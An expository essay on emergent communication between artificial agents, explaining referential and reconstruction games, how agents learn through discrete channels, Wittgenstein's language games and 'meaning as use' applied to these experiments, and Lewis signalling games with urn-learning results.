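# Language games between artificial agents: Wittgenstein, concept formation and grounding

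## How the experiments work

Emergent communication is the study of signalling systems that artificial agents develop by interacting, without anyone giving the signals a meaning beforehand. The agents are computer programs, usually small neural networks. Researchers set two or more agents a task that none can do alone, give them a channel for exchanging symbols, and reward them when they succeed. If the agents learn to succeed, they have found some use for the symbols, and much of the research is about finding out what that use is. Papers in the field often cite Ludwig Wittgenstein, the philosopher who tied the meaning of a word to its use. He imagined a builder whose whole language is a handful of words, such as "slab", that tell an assistant which stone to bring. He called a piece of language together with the activity it belongs to a language game, and AI researchers adopted the name for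 their own scripted interactions.

Most experiments use a version of a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969 in his analysis of convention. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026), a survey of about ten years of this work, calls it by far the most common task.

### One round of the game

In a simple example, there are four objects: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. At the start of each round, the computer picks one at random as the target, say the red square. One agent, the sender, is given a description or picture of the target as input. It then sends one of four symbols (1, 2, 3 or 4) over the channel, which is whatever the experiment lets pass from one agent to the other. The other agent, the receiver, gets the symbol and all four objects in shuffled order, and has to choose an object.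 The three objects that are not the target are called distractors. If the receiver chooses the red square, both agents get a reward of 1. Otherwise both get 0.

In this referential game, a receiver that ignored the symbol would win one round in four. With four symbols, the sender and receiver can win every round, because each object can have its own symbol. With only two, they can win at most half the rounds, because two symbols can't distinguish four objects.

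Researchers vary almost everything in this set-up, but what matters most for what follows is whether the sender also sees the distractors. Suppose the receiver chooses between two of the four objects and the sender sees both. The agents can adopt any fixed order of the four objects, then use symbol 1 when the target comes earlier in that order than the other object and symbol 2 when it comes later. They will win every round. A sender that sees only the target cannot use this code, because the right symbol depends on the other object, so it needs a separate signal for each of the four objects to be sure of winning.

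One of the founding experiments with deep networks produced something close to the two-symbol solution. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, showed both agents the same two photographs, drawn from 463 categories, and let the sender emit one symbol. One design of sender used only two symbols in every configuration, even when 100 were available, and the agents still won 99 per cent of the test rounds. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, showed the sender only the target image and the receiver the target among 127 distractors, a setup they considered more realistic and harder to learn. Their sender could emit strings of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000.

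Seeing the distractors can also make learning easier. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) used scenes of up to ten objects and a sender that looks for the symbol that fits the target better than it fits anything else in the scene. Populations of these agents won 97 per cent of rounds on photographs of faces. When the sender considered only how well a symbol fitted the target, the success rate after the same amount of training averaged 38 per cent and varied widely between runs.

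In a reconstruction game, the receiver must rebuild the target from the signal alone, with no candidates to choose from. In the example, it would have to output "red" and "square", or draw a red square, and its score would depend on how close it came. Signals such as "the earlier of the two" are useless because there are no two objects to compare, so the sender has to convey every feature that counts toward the score. Bailey and colleagues compare the pair to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a code and then restores it, except that here the code is a sequence of symbols.

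A less common variant gives the sender several targets at once. In *CtD* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026), for instance, the sender might see a blue circle and a blue square, and the receiver must then find a blue object among objects that are not blue. The sender has to convey what the targets have in common, so a private name for one object is not enough.

Some experiments describe each object to the agents as a list of features, with separate slots for colour and shape, while others give them raw pictures. Agents that receive feature lists and end up with a symbol for red have found a use for a distinction that the experimenters had already drawn, whereas agents that start from pictures have to find the distinction first.

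### How the agents learn

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. The sender's output is a probability for each symbol, and the receiver's is a probability for each candidate. Untaught agents start with random weights and no human language. At first, a sender shown the red square may send any of the four symbols, and the receiver may respond to any symbol by choosing any candidate.

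Sooner or later the sender emits 3 for the red square and the receiver happens to choose the red square. Both get the reward. The training procedure then changes the weights so that the sender becomes a little more likely to emit 3 for the red square, and the receiver a little more likely to choose the red square on receiving 3. This makes the pair more likely to succeed in the same way again, which reinforces the link further. It also makes 3 a worse signal for the blue circle, because the receiver will tend to choose the red square instead, so the sender gradually shifts to another symbol for the blue circle. After thousands or millions of rounds the pair usually settles on a code that works. A different early accident would have led to a different code that worked as well.

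Learning is not entirely smooth, because each agent has to adapt to a partner that is also changing. A signal that worked a thousand rounds ago may fail now, and Havrylov and Titov give this as one reason the sender's task is hard.

### Getting a learning signal through a discrete channel

Neural networks ordinarily learn by gradient descent. The training program measures the error in the output, calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The calculation runs backwards from the error through the layers of the network, so it is called backpropagation. It requires every step to be smooth, meaning that a tiny change in the input produces a correspondingly tiny change in the output.

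Backpropagation cannot use the receiver's error to adjust the sender's weights, because the choice of symbol does not change smoothly with those weights. Suppose the sender gives its four symbols the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and sends the most likely one. Raising 0.4 to 0.41 leaves the symbol unchanged, so the error stays the same. When two symbols are nearly tied, a tiny change can switch the symbol and make the error jump. Drawing the symbol at random according to the probabilities, as senders commonly do in training, also blocks backpropagation. The receiver can still learn in the ordinary way, since everything that happens after the symbol arrives is smooth.

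Researchers could avoid the problem by letting the sender transmit a list of real numbers. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, explain that each agent would then in effect have access to the other's internal states, and the two would amount to a single large network, whereas a discrete channel keeps them separate.

One way round the obstacle is REINFORCE, a rule from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards. It makes no attempt to send the error back through the channel. The sender tries a message, sees what reward comes back, and adjusts its weights $\theta$ accordingly:

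$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the target, $m$ is the message sent, and $\pi_\theta(m \mid x)$ is the probability the sender gave it. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid x)$ is the direction to move the weights to make the message more likely. $R$ is the reward, $\eta$ sets the step size, and $b$ is a baseline, typically the average reward so far. The update makes the message more likely if the reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

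A small calculation shows the rule at work. Let the sender have one adjustable score for each of the four symbols when it sees the red square, let all four symbols start out equally likely, and let $b$ be 0.25, the chance rate. With a step size of 1, a win raises the probability of the symbol just sent from 25 to about 41 per cent, and a loss lowers it to about 21 per cent. (Actual experiments take much smaller steps.)

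REINFORCE is noisy because the sender learns from each reward only how one message did on one occasion, not how other messages would have done. The number of possible messages grows as $|V|^L$, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $L$ the length of the message, so Havrylov and Titov's sender had about $10^{56}$ full-length messages to explore. Many experimenters therefore use REINFORCE only where they need it. *EGG* (2019), a software toolkit for these games, supports a hybrid in which the receiver learns by backpropagation and only the sender by REINFORCE. In a similar approach by Toquebiau and colleagues, the sender does not change after a failed round, while the receiver learns which object was the target and corrects itself.

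The other common method replaces the hard choice with a smooth imitation of it. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) sets it out. Start from the sender's probabilities $p_i$, take their logarithms, and add to each an independent random number $g_i$ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution. The symbol with the highest total is then an exact random draw according to the $p_i$. So far the choice is as abrupt as before. The method now swaps "take the highest" for a weighted blend:

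$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how concentrated the blend is on the symbol with the highest total. If the four totals are 1.0, 0.5, −0.2 and −1.0, a temperature of 1 puts roughly half the weight on the first symbol and 30 per cent on the second. A temperature of 0.1 puts more than 99 per cent on the first, and as $\tau$ falls towards 0 the blend approaches a single symbol. Every operation in the formula is smooth, so training can propagate the receiver's error back to the sender.

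Blends create their own problem, because a mixture of symbols can carry far more information than one symbol. When Havrylov and Titov trained agents on blends and then tested them on discrete symbols, success fell by up to 20 per cent. To address this, they used the "straight-through" version, in which the sender transmits a discrete symbol but the backward calculation is done as if it had sent the blend. This makes the gradient slightly wrong. They compared it with an estimate of the true gradient and found that, after 400 updates, it pointed in broadly the right direction more than 99 per cent of the time.

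In their experiments, REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates as the straight-through method, though it did better when messages were one symbol long. The straight-through method is less realistic, however. Rita, Michel and colleagues (2024) remark in *Language Evolution with Deep Learning* that passing the exact error from receiver to sender treats the two as if they were mentally connected, which no two speakers are. This hardly matters to an engineer, but it matters a good deal to anyone using the experiment to study how separate individuals arrive at a language. Bailey and colleagues find no clear answer as to whether one method yields more language-like codes than the other.

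### From robots to language models

In the 1990s, Luc Steels and others began simulating populations of agents, some with robot bodies, that built up a vocabulary by playing many games in pairs. *A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* (Nevens, Van Eecke and Beuls, 2019) describes a procedure in which an agent that lacks a suitable word invents one and its partner adopts it. When a word works, both agents raise its score and lower the scores of competing words. These early agents did not learn by gradients. Research slowed for some years until deep learning revived it, according to *Emergent Language-Based Coordination In Deep Multi-Agent Systems* (Baroni, Dessì and Lazaridou, 2022). *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a review of 181 publications, dates the upsurge to between 2016 and 2018. The newer agents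 could work from photographs, whereas earlier ones had mostly received symbolic descriptions. Since about 2024, researchers have also used pretrained language models in the games. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) prompts such models to devise special-purpose ways of communicating, and *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) has GPT-5 agents refer to the same things over repeated rounds. Because these models have already been trained on human language, Bailey and colleagues regard untaught agents as the better test of why an unstructured code develops structure.

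### What winning leaves open

A high score shows that the receiver can act on the sender's signals, but not that the agents share a code. Toquebiau and colleagues trained populations of ten in which five agents always sent and five always received. On scenes of three colours these populations won 97 per cent of rounds, yet two senders used the same symbol for the same target in the same scene only about 6 per cent of the time. The channel offered 100 symbols, so one sender could use symbol 3 where another used 17, and the receivers learned both. Even two agents may fail to share a code. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a pair that took turns at two roles in a game about fruits and tools and expressed the same meanings differently in each role.

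A high score also doesn't show that the signals stand for categories, meaning sets of things that the agents treat alike. If each of the four objects has its own symbol, the agents win every round, but the symbols work like proper names, and nothing in the code marks what the red circle and the red square have in common. Two symbols for "earlier" and "later" are even less like words for "red" or "square". Lazaridou and Baroni describe a similar case with photographs, in which the agents only compare the average brightness of patches of the two pictures. They think that agents develop a code that is sufficient for the task, and that hoping for more is "wishful thinking".

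Another open question is whether the signals extend to new cases. Suppose the researchers leave the blue square out of training and introduce it afterwards. Agents with a separate name for each object have no name for this one. Agents that use one symbol for colour and another for shape could combine "blue" from the blue circle with "square" from the red square, and be understood at the first attempt. What such a test proves depends on what the researchers held back, since a new photograph of a familiar kind of thing is much easier to handle than a new combination of features. Success on new objects also does not show that the agents have categories. Two agents that compare brightness can handle any two pictures that differ in brightness, including pictures of things they have never seen, without having a category for any of them.

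## Wittgenstein's language games

One answer to these doubts is that a signal with a use in a game already has a meaning, whatever else it lacks. The idea goes back to Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a book of short numbered remarks published two years after his death. Much of it is an argument between unnamed voices, and it is often hard to tell which side is his. The remarks that matter most for experiments with agents are among the first seventy or so.

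### Augustine and the builders

The book opens (§1) with Augustine's account of how he learned to speak. His elders named an object and moved towards it, and he grasped that the sound stood for the thing. Wittgenstein finds in this a general picture of language, in which words name objects, sentences combine names, and a word's meaning is the object it stands for. The picture suits nouns such as "table" and "bread". He shows its limits with the example of a shopkeeper who receives a slip marked "five red apples". The shopkeeper opens the drawer marked "apples", finds "red" on a chart of colour samples, and counts to five, taking out an apple of that colour at each number. He does something different with each word, and he never needs an object for "five" to stand for.

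In §2 Wittgenstein imagines a language that Augustine's description does fit. A builder calls out "block", "pillar", "slab" or "beam", and an assistant brings the stone he has learnt to bring at that call. Wittgenstein asks the reader to think of these four words as a complete language. In §6 it becomes the whole language of a tribe, whose children learn it by training. A teacher points to a slab and says "slab", but the same pointing combined with different training would have led to a different understanding. If the children had learnt to run away at the call, for example, "slab" would be a warning. The builders also appear in the earlier Brown Book, where, according to *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language* (2026), Wittgenstein means "trained" strictly in the sense in which people train animals, which fits reinforcement learning very well.

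Wittgenstein introduces the term "language-game" in §7 and applies it to the games by which children learn to talk, primitive languages like the builders', exercises such as repeating words after a teacher, and "the whole, consisting of language and the action into which it is woven". In §23 he adds that speaking is part of an activity, or of a "form of life", and lists many examples, including giving orders, reporting events, constructing an object from a drawing, guessing riddles, making jokes, asking, thanking, cursing and praying. There are countless such uses, and new ones appear while old ones die out. The same words can also be used in different games. "Five slabs" may be a report on what is in a pile or an order for five slabs, depending on the part the words play (§21).

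### What pointing leaves open

In §§28–38 Wittgenstein argues that pointing can teach a word's meaning only to a learner who already knows a good deal, so it is less simple than Augustine makes it look. If someone points to two nuts and says "That is called 'two'", the learner may think that "two" is the name of this group of nuts. If someone points to a person and gives a name, the learner may take it as the name of a colour or a race. The teacher can say "this *number* is called 'two'", but that helps only if the learner understands "number". It doesn't help that the teacher was concentrating on the number, since a learner could know this and still go on to use the word differently.

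To understand an explanation of a word, a learner needs some idea of the job the word will do. A person learns something about chess from "This is the king" only if he already knows what a piece in a game is (§31). His later use of the word shows how he understood the explanation (§29). On this view, Augustine describes the child as if it had arrived in a foreign country already speaking another language (§32).

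*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) points out that supervised learning, in which a program receives objects together with their labels, is teaching by pointing. Referential games share the ambiguity of pointing. When the computer marks the red square as the target, it picks out the object but not its colour or shape. If the sender always emits 3 for the red square, and no other red or square object appears, the agents' behaviour is equally consistent with 3 meaning "red", meaning "square" or being a proper name for that object. Experimenters can narrow the possibilities only by introducing other objects and observing how the agents use 3.

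Agents can communicate successfully many times without resolving the ambiguity. Steels and Belpaeme (2005), in *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*, presented simulated agents that develop shared colour words. In a commentary published alongside, the philosopher J. van Brakel imagined these agents meeting a second population, whose six words amount to "very bright", "medium bright", "dark", "unripe", "ripe" and "overripe". He surmised that the two populations would quite easily learn to communicate in a wide range of environments. He ran no simulation, but if he is right, agents could keep winning their language games while one population sorts things by colour and the other by brightness and ripeness.

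### Meaning as use, and concepts without edges

In §43, the most famous remark in the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein writes that for a large class of uses of the word "meaning", "though not for all", the word can be explained by saying that "the meaning of a word is its use in the language". *Meaningful play* (Correia, 2019), a doctoral thesis that compares Wittgenstein's later philosophy with signalling games, quotes the remark in the revised translation.

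In the remarks just before it, Wittgenstein attacks the idea that a name's meaning is the thing named. When Mr N. N. dies, his name keeps its meaning (§40). Suppose the builder calls for a tool named "N" without knowing that it is broken. The assistant may stand there at a loss, and one might then say that "N" has become meaningless. But the builders could also have a convention that the assistant shakes his head when a tool is broken, and then "N" still has a place in their game although the tool no longer exists (§41).

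Wittgenstein never says what all these language-games have in common, and in §65 of the revised *Philosophical Investigations* (2009) he raises this complaint against himself and accepts it. He says they have no one thing in common, and neither do games. Chess has a winner, but a child's game of throwing a ball against a wall doesn't. Chess and tennis both take skill, but the skills are very different. The similarities among games overlap and criss-cross, like build, features and gait among the members of a family, so he calls them "family resemblances" (§67). The concept of a game also has no fixed boundary. Someone can draw one for a special purpose, just as someone can define a pace as 75 centimetres, but people could measure in paces before that definition (§69). People explain what a game is by describing some games and adding that these and similar things are called "games".

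Family resemblance limits what experimenters can conclude about concepts. If a referential game tests for categories at all, it usually tests for ones whose members share a feature, such as being blue. Agents that master these have not shown that they could master a category like "game", whose members have no such shared feature. Family resemblance also makes it somewhat less important to ask whether the agents' code is really a language. If languages have no common essence, one can only list the ways the code resembles human languages and say which matter for the purpose at hand.

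### How the term entered AI

*Lexicon Formation in Autonomous Robots* (2014), a doctoral thesis, credits Steels and the researchers around him with bringing the idea into AI from the end of the 1990s. Its abstract opens with the slogan from §43 but omits "though not for all". In *Language Games for Autonomous Robots*, Steels (2001) defines a language game as "a sequence of verbal interactions between two agents situated in a specific environment". *Grounding adaptive language games in robotic agents* lists the parts of a game as a speaker, a hearer and a context of agents, objects and situations. It describes a naming game, in which the speaker has to identify an object using language.

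The children of the builders' tribe learn words that their elders already use, whereas Steels's agents have to invent theirs. Wittgenstein also counts inventing a name as a language-game, and mentions children naming their dolls (§27). Steels's robots can also point, at least until they have enough words. Their pointing is less ambiguous than pointing at the nuts in Wittgenstein's example, because the designers' script has already settled that the speaker is identifying an object, which is part of what Wittgenstein's learner must know beforehand.

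The purpose of the games also changed. Wittgenstein described primitive languages because they show clearly what words are for, which "disperses the fog" around the general notion of meaning (§5). Correia notes that Wittgenstein mostly used them negatively, to weaken philosophical preconceptions. Steels and his successors have a positive, empirical aim, and build games to find out how a vocabulary could arise. Correia thinks this extension is legitimate, provided that nobody mistakes the model for the essence of language. More recent authors use the term even more loosely. *Visually Grounded Language Learning* (2023), a survey, uses language games as a framework for comparing tasks that connect language with vision.

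### The argument from use

Experimenters rarely write out the argument that they draw from Wittgenstein. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) comes close. It holds that the symbols in its agents' protocol get their significance solely from their role in a history of successful interaction, and that the reward provides a public criterion of correctness. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, who look for messages that agents send about themselves, likewise set out to study "the linguistic practices that agents develop under task pressure". In steps, the argument runs:

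1. The meaning of a word lies in its use in an activity.
2. A referential game is an activity with a public test of success.
3. Trained agents use their signals regularly in the game.
4. So their signals have meaning in the game.

The first premise omits the restriction in §43. This may not matter much, because calls for objects in a simple cooperative task are among the best candidates for the "large class". A bigger problem is that many readers deny that §43 is a theory of meaning. In Correia's account of the dispute, Paul Horwich takes the remark to mean that facts about a word's use give it its meaning, and he applies this to every word. Martin Stokhof and Richard Rorty read it as methodological advice to stop looking for a thing called the meaning and look at how people use the expression. Correia sides with them, because a general definition of meaning would clash with everything Wittgenstein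 says about the variety of language.

If Correia is right, the first premise is unavailable, i.e. one cannot start from facts about use and derive the further fact that the signals *have* meanings. This limits experimenters less than it might seem to, because they can record every signal their agents send and every response to it, and so can follow the advice more thoroughly than any student of a human language. David Lewis, whose signalling game underlies most of these experiments, first proposed to describe signalling in other terms and "leave meaning to look after itself". In Correia's view, he then abandoned this plan by defining what each signal means, and later writers went further. Simon Huttegger, for example, held that signals refer to pairs of states and acts, but only once a signalling system is in place. This makes it unclear when, during gradual learning, a signal would acquire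 its meaning.

Against the second premise, one can say that a referential game is too thin to count. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) stresses that an utterance is a move in a language-game only within publicly shared ways of going on, and that these belong to a form of life. For *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, the agents' form of life is their shared architecture, learning history and goal, which stretches the phrase a long way. However, the builders' life is thin too, and Wittgenstein tells readers not to be troubled that their language consists only of orders (§18). The difference that seems to matter more is that the builder wants the slab for something. In a referential game the receiver picks the target, both agents get a number, and the round is over. (Whether a number can set a standard of correct use, or only cause behaviour, depends on what one makes of Wittgenstein's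 remarks on rules.)

The third premise is true of a pair of agents that has settled on a code. In a population, it may be true only of each sender separately, as it was when senders in some of Toquebiau and colleagues' populations seldom agreed on a symbol. It is not obvious what "use in the language" would refer to in such a population.

Even if all three premises hold, they show only that symbol 3 has some use in the game, without identifying that use. Symbols for "earlier" and "later" in an arbitrary ordering of objects have a use, and so do symbols that compare the brightness of two photographs. So the argument doesn't support the claim that agents have developed a word for red. That claim needs evidence of how they use the symbol across enough different cases to rule out the alternatives.

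### Is it Augustine's picture again?

A game in which agents name objects looks a lot like the Augustinian picture of language that Wittgenstein set out to criticise. In *On sticking labels*, a commentary on Steels and Belpaeme, Maes (2005) argued that the assumptions behind their agents' architecture fit this picture, that they had addressed these assumptions only superficially, and that it was too early to draw conclusions about the evolution of human language from such models. Harnad, in *Language and the game of life*, also replying to Steels and Belpaeme, agreed that language is not merely naming but did not want to defend Wittgenstein. In his view, language is not a game either, and it evolved because it lets people acquire new categories by instruction, without the trial and error that other species need.

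Some evidence suggests that the field has absorbed Augustine's picture without noticing Wittgenstein's criticism of it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Naming Game Dynamics* (2020), a review of mathematical models, calls Augustine's account plausible, compares it to a game for learning words, and presents Wittgenstein as someone who "elaborates further on the same topic", before continuing to Steels. The review omits that Wittgenstein designed the builders' language to fit Augustine's description. Correia cites David Stern's account of the method, in which Wittgenstein describes a case that suits the preconception as well as possible, then changes it until the preconception fails. In §8 he gives the builders numerals, colour samples, and the words "this" and "there". The builder can now call "d, slab, there" while showing a sample and pointing, and the assistant counts out slabs of that colour up to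 "d" and takes them to the place. "There" and "d" don't name building materials, and learning to use them is nothing like learning "slab".

Still, the objection doesn't invalidate the experiments. Even in §2 the call "Slab!" is more than a label, because the assistant has to fetch something. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025), whose author formalised some of Wittgenstein's games, similarly argues that a mason's call of "Brick!" cannot be reduced to a statement that is true or false. The receiver in a referential game also acts on the signal. Steels and Belpaeme describe their goal as "entirely practical", and one of their models lets success in communication reshape the agents' colour categories, so those agents do more than attach names to categories they already have. The habit of summing up the result as a dictionary, with a column of symbols and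 a column of things, does look Augustinian.

### Would richer games help?

Zubek, Korbak and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, extend this complaint to the whole field. They argue that most models reduce meaning to a mapping from discrete signals to discrete referents. In these models, the agents' actions and shared history contribute almost nothing to a signal's meaning. Communication usually has a single rewarded function, most often to describe something that the other agent cannot see. The symbols are also given from the start, although their origin is part of what needs explaining.

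They trace the habit partly to information theory, which treats communication as getting a message intact from one point to another. Lewis's 1969 book on convention uses the word "coordination" 138 times and "information" 11 times. Brian Skyrms's *Signals* (2010), which combined Lewis's game with information theory, uses "coordination" 7 times and "information" 358 times.

Zubek and colleagues doubt that building richer games is enough, because a more complex environment can leave the mapping unchanged. Their favourite counterexample is a very simple model by Grouchy and colleagues (2016). Robots move about an empty space, unable to see one another but able to hear each other's signals, and two robots that meet produce offspring. There is no explicit reward and no object to name. In most populations, a robot's signal came to correspond to its position along one dimension. In some, the two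 robots' signals later began to depend on each other, and the exchange steered both robots towards a meeting. It would be hard to list a fixed meaning for each signal in such an exchange.

Orders and questions, which are both on Wittgenstein's list, do have models, and so do warnings, which are not on it:

- **Orders.** In a simulation by Mordatch and Abbeel (2018), agents tell each other what to do and with which landmark. The symbol for "go to" came before the symbol for the landmark, which let the receiver move to a central position while it waited for the rest.
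- **Questions.** Schulz and colleagues (2012) had robots play games called "how far" and "what direction", but there the script poses the question. In a dialogue game by Kottur and colleagues (2017), one agent has to find out certain attributes of an object that only its partner sees, so its signals can work as questions.
- **Warnings.** The simulated creatures of Loula and colleagues (2010), modelled on vervet monkeys, developed alarm calls for different predators. They first reacted to any call by looking around, and later fled, hid or climbed a tree according to the call.

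The ordinary referential game, by contrast, does not even distinguish orders from reports. Symbol 3 could mean "the target is the red square" or "choose the red square", and nothing the agents do favours either reading. To distinguish them, a game would have to include situations in which the receiver learns a fact without having to act on it in one fixed way.

Adding one use at a time also misses how the same words move between games in Wittgenstein's examples. The robots of Schulz and colleagues partly reproduce this movement. They first agreed on names for the places where they met, then used those names to develop words for distance and direction. With both sets of words they could arrange to meet at a place and could name places that neither had visited. The names gained new uses, which supports the richer-games reply, although the designers had scripted the games and their order.

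None of the models that Zubek and colleagues discuss has agents that make jokes, and it isn't clear what the reward for a joke would be. A designer could reward the sender whenever the receiver emits a "laugh" signal, but the pair would then learn to exchange two signals for a reward, and nothing about the first signal would make it a joke.

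## How arbitrary signals become conventions

Agents that have to invent their signals can't agree on a code in advance, because they would need a language to do it. David Lewis addressed this problem in *Convention* (1969). According to Zubek and colleagues, he wanted to defend the idea of truth by convention against the philosopher W. V. Quine.

### Lewis's game

The game consists of states, signals and acts. A state $s$ occurs with probability $p(s)$. The sender observes the state and sends a signal. The receiver observes only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has exactly one right act, and both agents receive a payoff of 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise. In a referential game, the states are the possible targets and the acts are the receiver's possible choices.

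Let $\sigma$ be the sender's rule for turning states into signals, $\rho$ the receiver's rule for turning signals into acts, and $u$ the payoff. The average payoff is then

$$U(\sigma,\rho)=\sum_{s} p(s)\,u\big(s,\rho(\sigma(s))\big)$$

Lewis called a pair of rules a signalling system if the receiver always ends up doing the right act, so that $U=1$.

Suppose two agents have a signalling system with equally many states, signals and acts. If the sender alone changes its signal for one state, the receiver will respond with the act for another state, and both agents lose whenever the first state comes up. If the receiver alone changes its response to a signal, both lose whenever that signal arrives. An agent that changes its rule alone therefore does strictly worse, which makes the system a strict Nash equilibrium. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues note in *Some dynamics of signaling games* that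 signalling systems are the only strict equilibria in such games. In a weaker equilibrium, for example, the sender chooses signals without regard to the state and the receiver ignores them. An agent that changes its rule alone then can't gain, but it need not lose.

With $n$ states and $n$ signals, the sender has $n$ choices of signal for the first state, $n-1$ for the second, and so on, and these choices determine the receiver's rule. There are therefore $n!$ signalling systems: 2 for two states, 24 for four, and more than 3.6 million for ten. All are equally good because, as Skyrms pointed out in a draft of *Signals* (2008), switching the signals around in the same way in both rules leaves every payoff unchanged. The signals are arbitrary in this sense, and someone who knew only the payoffs couldn't work out which code a pair was using. Each agent keeps to the code because the other does,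 although a different code would have worked as well.

This explains why agents keep a code once they have it, but not how they find one. Lewis assumed rational players with common knowledge of their situation. Peter Godfrey-Smith, in his *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, thinks these assumptions limited the model's influence on philosophers who wanted a naturalistic account of meaning, because Lewis's players already have thoughts about things. Skyrms replaced rational choice with evolution and trial-and-error learning, which don't require such thoughts.

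### Learning with urns

The simplest version has two equally likely states, 1 and 2, two signals, A and B, and two acts, also numbered 1 and 2. The sender has an urn for each state, containing one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, containing one ball marked 1 and one marked 2. In each round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal on it. The receiver draws a ball from the urn for that signal and does the act on it. Both then put their balls back. If the act's number matches the state's, each adds another ball of the kind it drew to the same urn, and otherwise they change nothing.

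The table shows the sender's urns over five rounds of one possible game. "1A" is the number of A balls in the urn for state 1, and so on. The table omits the receiver's urns because their counts match the sender's. Both agents add balls only after a win, so the receiver's urn A always has as many 1 balls as the sender's urn 1 has A balls.

| Round | State, signal, act | Result | 1A | 1B | 2A | 2B | Chance of winning the next round |
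|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 2, A, 2 | win | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 51.4% |
| 2 | 1, A, 2 | loss | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 51.4% |
| 3 | 1, B, 1 | win | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 55.6% |
| 4 | 2, A, 2 | win | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 58.7% |
| 5 | 1, A, 1 | win | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 53.3% |

After four rounds the agents are moving towards a code in which A goes with state 2 and B with state 1. The win in round 5 sets them back, because it reinforces A for state 1. Such setbacks become rarer as the balls accumulate.

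Writing $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ for the four numbers of balls in the order of the table, the chance of winning is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{(ad-bc)^2}{2(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}$$

The difference $ad-bc$ is zero when the sender uses A and B in the same proportions in both states, which makes the signals useless. Any other value gives the agents a better than even chance of success, and its sign shows which of the two codes they are moving toward.

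Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* (2009) that, with probability 1, learning ends in one of these two codes, each equally likely, and the agents' success rate approaches 100 per cent. They show that the difference, measured in shares of the balls, tends to move further from zero, and that chance fluctuations prevent it from settling at zero. The hardest part of the proof is showing that no state's or signal's share of the balls shrinks to zero. The result is strong for such simple learners, who, as Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès remark in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011), may not even be aware that they are in a communication game.

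Most pairs of agents reach a signalling system fairly quickly. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) ran the two-state game 1,000 times for a million plays each. By the end, the success rate was typically above 99.9 per cent. Three runs were still below 80 per cent, but these also approached a signalling system when he ran them longer.

### Where learning gets stuck

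The two-state result doesn't generalise to larger games. Barrett counted a run as a failure if its success rate was below 80 per cent after a million plays. With three states, three signals and three acts, 9.6 per cent of runs failed. With four of each, 21.9 per cent failed, and with eight, 59.4 per cent. Running the four-state game for longer barely helped. In smaller samples, 17 per cent of runs still failed after ten million plays and 19 per cent after a hundred million.

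One of Barrett's three-state runs shows partial pooling, a failure in which some of the states share a signal. The sender used two signals for state A, 56 and 44 per cent of the time, and a single signal for both B and C. When the receiver got the shared signal, it did act B 62 per cent of the time and act C 38 per cent. The agents always succeeded in state A but only half the time in B and C combined, for an overall success rate of two thirds.

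The sender cannot fix this alone by reassigning one of A's two signals to state C, because the receiver responds to both signals with act A, and the sender would then fail every time in state C. *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* (Barrett and Zollman, 2008) gives an example in which the receiver divides its responses to the shared signal evenly. A sender that switches to a separate signal for each state lowers the success rate from two thirds to one half. Both agents would have to change together, and they have no way to arrange this.

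Argiento and colleagues had left open whether urn learners could stay in such states permanently or were only very slow to leave them. Hu and colleagues settled the question. They proved that the expected payoff rises on average over time, but that learning still has a positive probability of ending in any arrangement where every state and signal is in use and no state with several signals shares any of them with another state. Barrett's pooled run fits this description. Skyrms had written in 1996 that "the emergence of meaning is a moral certainty", but he quotes and retracts the line in a later chapter, *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*.

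Unequal probabilities make signalling systems harder to reach. When one of three states occurred 80 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent each, none of Barrett's 100 runs reached a signalling system. In 37 of them the success rate was about 80 per cent, which the receiver could have achieved by ignoring the signals and always doing the act for the common state. People seem to have similar trouble. Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues (2015), in *David Lewis in the Lab*, found that small groups quickly develop signalling conventions without explicit agreement, but are less likely to do so when there are more than two states or when some states are more common than others.

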